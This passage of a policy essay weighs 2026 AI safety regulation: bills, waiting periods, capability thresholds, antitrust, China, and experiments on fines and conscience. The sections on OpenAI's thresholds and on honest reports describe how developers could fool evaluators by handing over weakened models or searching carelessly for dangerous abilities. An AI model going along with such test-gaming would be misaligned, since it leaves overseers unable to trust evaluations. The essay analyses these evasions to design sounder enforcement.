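Neither the president nor Congress has yet imposed such a rule. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

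The signatories are Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, so the accord includes the leading American developers but no Chinese ones. It sets no fine, but it probably has more force than a purely private agreement. The White House set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, and a company that ignored it would offend a very powerful customer. President Trump had shown in February how much he could hurt such a company, when he ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic. But companies can't easily predict a penalty that depends on the president's mood, and he could use it against a careful developer as easily as a reckless one. Amodei's proposal for model testing therefore includes safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

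According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering making the accord's framework binding. That would settle the question of penalties, but audits alone would not slow the race between AI developers.

### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, a bipartisan House bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. That version also aimed for uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

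The Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her version with two newer proposals. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
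| Who proposed it | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill, not law | Bill, not law | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a model must do | Undergo evaluation; no binding federal safety standards | Win approval before release | Meet government standards before release or internal use |
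| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | The regulator may set them |

The SAFE AI Act does best on detection, because evaluators inside a company can see its unreleased models. It is also the only one of the three that would let a regulator limit how quickly capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources go into a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. A company that broke such a limit could have its model blocked. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

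Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to stop a model. In the three-developer model, the race lasts 18 months at full speed. On that timeline, a regulator would receive most of its powers just as the race ended. Emergency orders might cover the gap, but officials would have to decide when to issue them without the inspectors and standards that the rest of the law would provide.

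Any law that requires testing before release also needs enough testers. If companies may release a model whenever the testers miss their deadline, an understaffed agency will let through models it has barely examined. If companies must wait until testing is finished, one slow office can hold up the whole industry, and the companies will lobby to weaken the requirement. A legislator who wants a strict rule should therefore care about the agency's budget almost as much as its legal powers.

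Congressman Sam Liccardo proposes a different way to keep the rules up to date. Under a bill he describes in an opinion article, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, would define the industry's best practices for each kind of risk and raise the standard as companies improved. A company whose model met the standard would be protected from liability under state law. This rule would be easy to revise, but it would be only as strict as the best company's practices. By Stelling and colleagues' scoring, even the best practices of twelve companies combined would meet only about half of the criteria. If every company stopped improving, the standard would stop rising too. Companies that met it would also lose one reason to take care, because injured people could no longer sue them under state law for that kind of harm.

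These bills are more likely to pass after the November elections, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as the blogger Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. But the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, and if President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him.

### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five parts, which, according to Parekh's summary, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Capability thresholds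 would stop a model whose safety and security had not improved enough to match its abilities.

The waiting period would last 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. To illustrate its effect, suppose each new model takes 120 days of work with today's tools and doubles the speed of research as soon as the company is allowed to use it. The table shows the day each model would be ready.

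| Waiting period | First new model | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 120 | Day 180 | Day 210 | Day 225 |
| 14 days | Day 120 | Day 187 | Day 224 | Day 246 |
| 90 days | Day 120 | Day 225 | Day 285 | Day 330 |

Without a wait, the intervals halve each time, so in theory the company would have infinitely many models by day 240. Real research would hit other limits long before that, such as a shortage of chips. The 90-day wait delays the fourth model by 105 days, and it has more effect the faster AI speeds up research. Progress still accelerates because the company eventually uses each model, but evaluators have three months to examine it first.

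Because the law would bind all the leading American developers, none of them would fall behind another by waiting. Violations would be hard to detect, because customers can see when a company releases a model but not how the company uses it internally. Enforcement would therefore require the embedded evaluators that Amodei also proposes, and they would have to read the records of how staff use the model. Anthropic's own rule allows a new model to work on safety and security during the wait. That exception is sensible, but much research makes a model both safer and more capable, so a company in a hurry could describe most of its work as safety research. It could also split one large advance into several small ones, none of which counts as "significantly more capable".

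### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. It praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but it also says companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its two principles, as quoted in Downes (2026), are that the limits should evolve and that progress beyond each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

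OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower number means better prediction. The measure is convenient because a checker with access to the models can test them all on the same text and compare the results. But the later stages of training can make a model much better at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity. A company trying to stay below a capability limit would also want a poor score, and it could get one by giving inspectors a weakened version of its model. That would be easier than what Volkswagen's engineers did, which was to program diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

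Constantin points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The proposal therefore passes only the fourth test. Downes's description of it as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" is too harsh for a first outline, especially as OpenAI has elsewhere supported mandatory national requirements. OpenAI argues in a separate policy statement that governments should set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, and that a company that can't meet them without slowing down should put safety first. But unless somebody other than the companies decides, an evolving limit can always be raised when a company reaches it.

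This vagueness extends well beyond OpenAI. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" AI development would involve. He expects governments to try it fairly soon, perhaps after more accidents, and fears they will choose a flawed mechanism if nobody has prepared a better one.

### Would the largest companies write the rules for themselves?

When large companies ask for regulation, economists tend to look for how the companies would benefit. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot will organize and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little won't. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

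Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for the Federal Trade Commission, argued in 1983 that a moral cause helps businesses get regulation that benefits them. Baptists in the American South wanted the law to close liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same law because it removed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied the moral argument, and politicians could please both groups. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this story to AI in 2023, casting people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and executives who want protection from start-ups as the bootleggers. In 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei writes in his September essay that Anthropic has put up with this accusation for years.

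The accusers have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed Amodei's September proposal and has argued with him all year about open models and China. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build AI. These interests don't show who is right, but they mean a legislator can't tell whether a rule is in the public interest just from which companies support or oppose it.

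A rule that protects large firms usually does so through fixed costs. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The AI laws and proposals mostly avoid this by exempting smaller developers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large companies, the original FRONTIER Act has tiers, and Amodei's proposal covers only developers near the frontier. A waiting period also burdens the leading company most if a follower's weaker models don't count as "significantly more capable" and its research can continue without interruption, so a company that wanted to lock in its lead would be unlikely to choose that version of the rule.

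Open models are a more difficult case. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy the model and run it privately. A law that required every developer to monitor its users or withdraw a dangerous model would apply to all companies equally, but it would make open publication impossible and benefit companies that sell access to closed models. There would be a good reason for this difference, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Such a law should be judged by whether the models it restricts are dangerous enough to justify it. The EU's act takes this into account by exempting open models from some of its paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk.

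Stigler's theory also predicts a kind of capture that Andreessen and Sacks mention less often. A large company may prefer a weak law to no law if it prevents a stricter one. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks it might even have made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was, and he feared it would prevent stronger regulation later. The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic's commercial interest in avoiding strict regulation shaped its lobbying.

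Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei, who wrote in November that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law and that complying with AI regulations should not by itself shield a company from liability. But Amodei wants companies to be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, which courts judge partly by what others in the industry do. If every developer skipped the same precaution, each could argue that it had behaved normally, and a liability rule meant to discourage racing would have least effect when everyone raced. Eucken's liability principle would support a stricter rule.

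Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and he sees no reason to entrust the design of regulation to one of the competitors. Legislators will still need the companies' technical knowledge, but they can use it without adopting the companies' bill text. They can also insist that the companies say publicly which proposals they support.

### Antitrust law

Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down if governments are slow to act. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges are especially harsh on agreements between rivals to reduce output, and an agreement to delay new models closely resembles one. A good motive is not a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against each other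 on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings, but the justices rejected this because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public and only Congress could make an exception.

Regulators and courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of having agreed for years to hold back equipment that would have reduced smog. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as cooperation on pollution research. They settled without admitting guilt and promised not to make such agreements in the future. An agreement between AI developers on the pace of development could likewise become an agreement to avoid expensive safety improvements.

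Some forms of cooperation carry more legal risk than others. Developers can publish safety research, warn each other about accidents and jointly ask Congress for a law. They can probably also agree on how to test a model, as long as each still decides for itself when to release it. A promise that nobody will train a model above a certain size until next year is legally much riskier, but such a promise would change how developers compete.

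Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety. Senators also tried to add one to the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors whether an exemption is needed. Courts may already be able to tell narrow, genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, but a company that would have to wait years for a favorable ruling may decide not to take the risk. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose ways to organize safety talks without one.

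Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He is right about the measures he was discussing, such as admitting outside evaluators, because each company can take them alone. An agreement to slow down is different, and any company that cites antitrust law as its reason for not slowing down should at least say which agreement it would sign if the law allowed it.

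A narrow antitrust exemption would probably do more good than harm if it covered only safety measures, required a government official to attend meetings, barred any discussion of prices, wages or customers, and expired after a few years. Companies could then lawfully promise each other to be careful, but they would face no penalty for breaking the promise unless they had also agreed on one. A US exemption also would not bind the EU's competition authorities. A law requiring every developer to wait avoids both problems, because the companies would be obeying an order rather than making an agreement.

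### Rivals beyond the law's reach

No American or European law can control what a Chinese company does inside China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, explains why this matters. Chinese companies already build models close to the frontier. If the United States paused and China didn't, Chinese models would catch up and eventually pull ahead, and the danger of an AI that nobody controls might be just as great as before. According to the article, people worried about AI safety have proposed either throttling Chinese development or making a deal with China.

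The United States has room for some delay because its companies are ahead, though Amodei estimates that their lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. How long that lead would last depends on how fast both sides move. If American developers were nine months ahead and halved their speed, for example, it would depend on how fast their competitors moved.

| Speed of Chinese developers, compared with the normal American speed | How long the American lead lasts |
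| --- | --- |
| 100% | 18 months |
| 75% | 3 years |
| 60% | 7½ years |
| 50% or less | It never disappears |

If the controls on China have no effect, the Americans lose their lead after a year and a half at half speed and gain nine months for safety work, less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If the controls slow China by a quarter, the Americans gain a year and a half. Chinese developers would probably also slow down somewhat if American models stopped improving so quickly, because they train partly on those models' outputs.

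Amodei wants to restrict China's supply of chips and its use of American models' outputs. Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports. The Chip Security Act would make it possible to check where exported chips are, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. Some chips get past such controls. In early December, members of Congress questioned Huang about Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that he denied knowing of any diversion. Controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, so they may delay China less each year.

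Throttling makes a deal harder because Chinese officials are unlikely to trust a country that is trying to hold them back, but it also gives the United States something to offer. The subtitle of the article on a deal, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that the United States would relax its controls if China agreed to slow down. Buchanan would recognize this as compensation for a party that gives something up. But China could break its promise and still keep the chips the United States had sold it.

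The value of a deal therefore depends on verification. ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be hardest. His ranking is based on what governments would accept, but the harder agreements would also require more intrusive inspections. Anyone can test whether a released model helps with weapons. Inspectors need access to a model to test it before release, and they need to know what researchers do with it every day to enforce a speed limit.

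Computing power is easier to check. Large data centers are visible from the air and use a lot of electricity. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could compare the number sold with the number they find. They could then enforce a limit on the largest training runs with some confidence, though a government might still hide a small data center or use better methods to build a stronger model with the same chips. Nobody has yet shown that inspectors could read a rival's training records without learning its secrets, which is why the July letter asked for technical tools as well as a treaty.

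Amodei compares a speed limit on AI development to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. Those treaties left each side with enough missiles to deter the other, and in his view, slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" similarly gives up little strategic advantage. The comparison is encouraging because the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements despite distrusting each other at least as much as the United States and China do now. However, breaches of an AI speed limit would probably be harder to detect, since satellites could count missile silos. So far the United States and China have taken a much smaller step, a hotline arranged by the White House for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline, which would let each side warn the other about an accident but commits neither to slow down.

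## Can rules do without conscience?

Each of these agreements needs people to draft it, campaign for it and report the companies that break it. That work takes time and money, and every competitor benefits from it whether or not it helped. Order ethicists therefore have to explain why firms that will not hold back for the common good would work for a rule that forces them to. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom calls the writing of rules a "second-level dilemma" (Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*). Critics can repeat the objection at every level, because a rule that made firms help to write rules would also need volunteers to establish it.

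Order ethicists can reply that a firm gives up much less by supporting a rule than by holding back alone. In the two-firm example, a firm that is careful while its rival rushes gives up 20 points, whereas a rule that makes both careful raises each firm's payoff from 20 to 45. Suppose a firm can give up 4 points to run a campaign that makes the rule 20 percentage points more likely. The firm's expected gain from the rule is 5 points (20% of 25), so it should run the campaign even if its rival does nothing.

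If each campaign adds only 10 percentage points, a firm that campaigns gives up 4 points to gain 2.5. Each firm would gain 1 point if both campaigned, but each would rather leave the work to the other. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but a firm now sacrifices only 1.5 points for the common good instead of 20. Managers with only a little public spirit might do that. The objection therefore shows that self-interest alone may not be enough to get a rule written, but it doesn't defeat order ethics.

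The reply fails for a firm that expects to do better without the rule. The leader in the earlier example gets 60 points if both firms race and 45 under a rule that erases its lead, so it would gain by spending one point on lobbying that made the rule 10 percentage points less likely. The follower has 65 points at stake and has reason to spend far more lobbying for the rule, but in practice the leader probably has more revenue and better contacts. A firm that expects to lose only 10 points in a disaster gains 2.5 points from the rule, so it will hardly campaign for it.

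### Groups that choose their own fines

In laboratory experiments, people are more willing to make and enforce rules than purely self-interested players would be. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people keep agreements that no outside authority enforces. In the more tempting version of their game, each of eight students had 25 tokens to invest per round. A token earned 5 cents in a safe investment. A common fund paid more at first, but its return fell as the group put more into it, as a fishing ground yields less when too many boats use it. Each student gained by investing heavily in the fund, but together they invested so much that the group earned less than if everyone had held back.

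| What the students could do | Share of the maximum the group earned |
| --- | --- |
| Invest without talking | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Pay to fine each other, without talking | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the gain |
| Talk once, then pay to fine each other | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines |
| Agree on a plan and their own fines (four groups) | 93% |
| Fail to agree on a plan and fines (two groups) | 56% |

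The students often paid to fine other players, though a self-interested player never would, because the payer bears the whole cost and everybody shares the benefit. A few of those fined then took revenge on players they suspected of fining them. In the four groups that set their own fines, members broke the agreement only 4% of the time, compared with a defection rate of 42% in the two groups with no agreement. But six groups are very few, and the four that agreed may have had more cooperative members from the start.

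Talking helped even without fines. Students who could only talk broke their promises 13% of the time, and 5% of the time in an easier version with 10 tokens each. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* found that in a more realistic shared-resource game, informal agreements increased cooperation but punishment by other players did not. These results support relying on promises. However, the students broke more promises when they had more to gain, and they were playing for small sums, while an AI developer has billions at stake.

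Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach asked in 2006 whether people would choose to live under sanctions if they could avoid them. They had seven sets of 12 participants play 30 rounds. In each round, participants joined either a group whose members could punish and reward one another or a group whose members could not. Each then received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to their group's common project, which multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members. With all 12 people in one group, a contributor got back only 0.13 tokens for each one contributed. In the group with sanctions, a member could then pay one token to take three away from another member.

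In the experiment reported in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007), only 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions at first. They earned less than the others, 38 tokens against 44, because they punished so heavily. About 13% of all participants contributed a lot in the first round and also paid to punish those who did not. Free riders soon learned to contribute or leave. From the fifth round, generous members of the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group, and people began to switch to the group with sanctions. By the last round, 93% had chosen it, and they contributed nearly everything they had. Few people still deserved punishment, so the generous members who punished earned almost as much as those who didn't, with a difference of less than 2%.

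Self-interest attracted most participants to the group with sanctions, but only after a minority had enforced its standards at their own expense. Of the newcomers who switched to that group, 63% began punishing free riders immediately, although they would have earned more by leaving that to others. This is good evidence that rules and conscience can support each other, since a few principled people made the rule work, and the rule then made it less expensive for them to act on their principles.

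The result has held up fairly well. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities, and five of the seven laboratories met all their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64% of participants ended up in the group with sanctions. In both Oxford and Warsaw, members of that group contributed far more than outsiders but did not earn significantly more, so the gains from cooperation didn't always cover the cost of enforcing it. The pandemic forced the researchers to cancel sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, and the finding may not apply outside Europe.

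Participants in the experiment who stayed out of the group with sanctions got nothing from its common project, but a developer that stays out of a safety agreement still benefits from the lower risk of disaster and may also take customers from its more careful rivals. Developers are therefore unlikely to move toward strict rules as the participants did unless members get something that outsiders cannot have, such as the trade that members of the Montreal Protocol kept.

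In another experiment, Gürerk offered a group that could reward its members but not punish them. Cooperation began fairly high but then declined, partly because people mostly rewarded those who were already cooperating. Amodei's race to the top could weaken in the same way, since it relies on customers and recruits to reward careful companies. But a customer who chooses a reliable model gets a better product in return, whereas Gürerk's participants gave their rewards away. Gürerk also found, more favorably for Amodei, that people who had seen how well the group with punishment did in earlier sessions joined it more readily and wasted less on punishment. Similarly, a company that tries out a strict safeguard and publishes the results could make its rivals less afraid of a rule requiring it.

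Rules may also work better when the people they bind have chosen them. DeCaro, Janssen and Lee, in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, had 40 groups harvest from a shared resource. Groups that voted on their conservation rules and could enforce them cooperated most, and they kept cooperating after the researchers removed enforcement. Groups that had to enforce rules they had not voted on cooperated least. However, *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* found no significant difference in outcomes between imposed and chosen rules. These experiments give lawmakers some reason to consult developers, but they are little help in deciding how much influence developers should have. The participants set rules for a resource they shared, while most of the people an AI disaster could harm would have no vote in an industry body.

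### When a fine replaces guilt

Enforcement can also weaken the motives it is meant to support. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 1998 study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with children whose parents came late. After four weeks, six of the centers, selected at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at these centers rose from an average of 8 a week before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. When the centers dropped the fine after 12 weeks, the number did not fall, and it averaged almost 19 in the last four weeks of the study. The four centers without a fine stayed at about 8 to 10.

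*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, summarizes the best-known explanation, which is that the fine worked like a price. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the teacher late now felt like customers paying for her time. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so they may have feared that a center would eventually expel a child whose parents were often late. They learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and they remembered this after the fine was removed.

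Both explanations suggest that a small fine can be worse than none. If the law fines a developer $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, its managers may come to see $1 million as the price of breaking it, or conclude that the state will never do anything harsher. Gneezy and Rustichini do not think every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one would have stopped parents from arriving late. A French city also fined late parents, with the opposite result. It had involved parents in preparing the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the delay and the family's income, and the city kept the right to exclude a child as a last resort.

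People may also respond badly to control when it implies distrust. In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one player had 120 points and could give some to a second player, who received double. The second player could first require a minimum gift. When the minimum was 10 points, players held to it gave about 17.5 on average, while players left free to choose gave 23. With a minimum of 20, the difference was small, because the minimum was already close to what players gave freely.

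Later experiments make this effect look smaller. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) repeated the two lower-minimum versions three times with 364 participants. Its results largely conflicted with Falk and Kosfeld's, and the harm from control was mostly slight. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* found less harm when control took the form of impersonal rules. In another experiment, the players first made an informal agreement, and the harm disappeared when the minimum applied to both of them. Order ethicists should welcome these findings, because a rule for a whole industry is impersonal and doesn't single out any company as untrustworthy.

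The economist Samuel Bowles's *The Moral Economy* (2016) brings together much of this research and argues against David Hume's maxim that lawmakers should treat everyone as a knave, someone who cares only about his own interest. Homann and Buchanan test rules in much the same way. Bowles calls this approach "Machiavelli's mistake" because a law written for selfish people may make people more selfish. In one of his examples, Boston's fire department limited paid sick leave to 15 days a year in 2001 and docked the pay of firefighters who took more. The number who called in sick over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold.

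Kranton (2021), in a review of Bowles's book, writes that most of its experiments and case studies show incentives crowding out socially useful behavior, though some show the reverse. For instance, Ireland's small tax on plastic bags, introduced in 2002 after a public campaign against litter, cut their use by more than 90% within weeks. According to The Living Library's *The Moral Economy*, a summary of the book, Bowles thinks the damage comes from the message that everyone is expected to be selfish, rather than from incentives as such. Most of his evidence concerns individuals and small sums, and a company's board may respond to a large fine much more as Hume assumed.

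In the two-firm example, rushing gains a firm 15 points if its rival is careful and 20 if its rival rushes. Suppose its managers would feel as bad about rushing as about losing 22 points, and that a fine reduces their guilt.

| Rule | Expected fine | Guilt | Total cost of rushing | What the firm does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22 | 22 | Is careful in either case |
| A fine of 10, always collected | 10 | 8 | 18 | Copies its rival |
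| A fine of 25, always collected | 25 | 0 | 25 | Is careful in either case |
| A fine of 25, collected half the time | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | Rushes in either case |
| The same fine, but the guilt remains | 12.5 | 22 | 34.5 | Is careful in either case |

A large fine that the authority always collects deters violations whatever managers feel, as Homann would expect. But if the fine is small, or firms often escape it, it can do more harm than good by removing managers' guilt about breaking the rule. AI laws are likely to have this weakness for some years, because regulators are only beginning to learn how to detect violations. The laws should therefore describe fines as penalties for endangering people, and allow for a harsher sanction if needed, so that companies don't mistake the fines for fees.

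### Honest reports, employees and judgment

Even a well-enforced law depends on information from the people it regulates. An evaluator inside an AI company reads the staff's records and tests the models they provide. Employees who want to pass an inspection can search less thoroughly for a dangerous ability or hand over a weakened model, much as Volkswagen cheated on its emissions tests. A stricter rule can increase this temptation. If a bad test result stops a company's model for a month while its rivals carry on, an honest report costs the company about 2.5% of its expected earnings, by the earlier estimate.

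Competition can therefore discourage honesty even when the same law binds every developer. Lawmakers could weaken this effect by delaying every comparable model once one company finds a serious danger, or by being lenient with companies that quickly report their own mistakes. But a company would still have to decide to look for the danger, and outsiders cannot easily tell a careful search that found nothing from a careless one.

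Employees who speak up can make a moderate fine effective. Suppose inspectors catch only 10% of the firms that rush, so that a fine must exceed 200 points to deter them reliably. Now suppose 50 employees know that their company is breaking the rule, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

Together, the employees and inspectors expose the company 67% of the time, and a fine of just over 30 points is enough. Very few of these employees need the courage to report. But if fear or loyalty cuts each person's chance of reporting to 0.2%, the necessary fine rises to about 108 points. Colleagues also influence each other, so their decisions are not independent, and there may be no reports at all if everyone at the company believes that a worse rival would win. California's law protects employees who warn of catastrophic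 risks, but it cannot protect them from losing friends or the chance of a good job elsewhere in a small industry.

Rules also need interpretation, especially when the technology changes faster than the law. Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to resolve doubts about a model in the company's favor, whereas OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra in favor of caution. A regulator can review such decisions, but the company's staff usually make them first and know more about the model.

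More detailed rules take legislators longer to write, become outdated and encourage lawyers to look for whatever the text omits. Ostrom says that every new rule is an experiment that may fail, because nobody can fully predict how people will respond to it. She also thinks that no amount of monitoring can remove the temptation to cheat. She found that people who use a resource often write better rules for it than distant officials do. In a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, for example, farmers who ran their own canals of mud, rock and sticks got higher yields than those who relied on modern government-run systems. However, those farmers suffer when their own canals fail, while the damage from an AI disaster would be shared by the developers and the rest of the world.

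### How rules and conscience could share the work

Whether to rely on rules or conscience depends largely on how much restraint costs and how easily others can verify it. A year's delay could cost a developer a quarter of its expected earnings, and outsiders could at least see whether it had released a model, so a rule suits that case. Reporting a worrying test honestly usually costs much less, and outsiders may have no means of checking the report, so more depends on the company's conscience. Expensive safeguards that outsiders cannot check are the hardest case, and the one where better verification would help most, because a company has a strong reason to cheat and little chance of getting caught.

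Homann could accept this division, since he already asks firms to follow their conscience where rules are missing, as long as it doesn't ruin them. He complains that Ulrich's main work mentions the prisoner's dilemma only once, on less than half a page, and leaves individual morality to overcome it. The complaint is fair when applied to long delays, which few companies would accept alone, but much weaker when applied to honest testing, which a company can usually do without being ruined.

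Order ethicists would have to give up the stronger claim that a norm becomes invalid as soon as rivals could exploit those who follow it. *The Systematic Relationship between Ethics of Institutional Order and Behavioral Economics* argues that behavioral research greatly limits the force of arguments based on what self-interested people might do. It proposes a less demanding order ethics that would work alongside behavioral economics. *Behavioral Economics versus Order Ethics?* defends the model of the self-interested person as a way to find out when moral attitudes remain stable. Gürerk's results are compatible with both papers. Many participants were willing to punish free riders at their own expense, but this willingness was far easier to sustain once the group's success had made punishment cheap.

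Bowles's evidence is the hardest for constitutional economists to accommodate, because they want rules that would work even among knaves. They can keep that test and still explain a rule to the public in moral terms. They also have good reason to insist that conscience cannot replace checks on the regulator. Buchanan already relied on a few public-spirited citizens to work on better rules, and the minority who paid to punish in Gürerk's experiment suggest that such people exist.

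Amodei should find the division easy to accept, since he asks for rules himself. Under it, a responsible company tests new safeguards, reports honestly and supports laws that would bind it too. But the company can't cite its good culture as a reason for weaker inspection, because outsiders can't observe that culture directly and a later chief executive may change it.

Ulrich would accept strict rules but reject the idea that conscience matters only where no rule applies. A company also has to decide which laws to lobby for, how much profit to give up until they pass, and whether to obey their purpose or only their wording. He would expect managers to justify those decisions to the people put at risk by them. Heath's principle that a firm must not profit from a market failure is more precise, and an engineer could use it when her company's lawyers tell her that the law doesn't forbid what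 she has been asked to do.

Each side could support protecting employees who report dangers. For Homann, this protection makes it less risky for them to act on their conscience, and for Buchanan, it provides a check that doesn't depend on the good intentions of managers or officials. Amodei could use it to show that Anthropic's promises deserve trust. Ulrich would add that the company should want to hear the warnings even when nobody could force it to listen.
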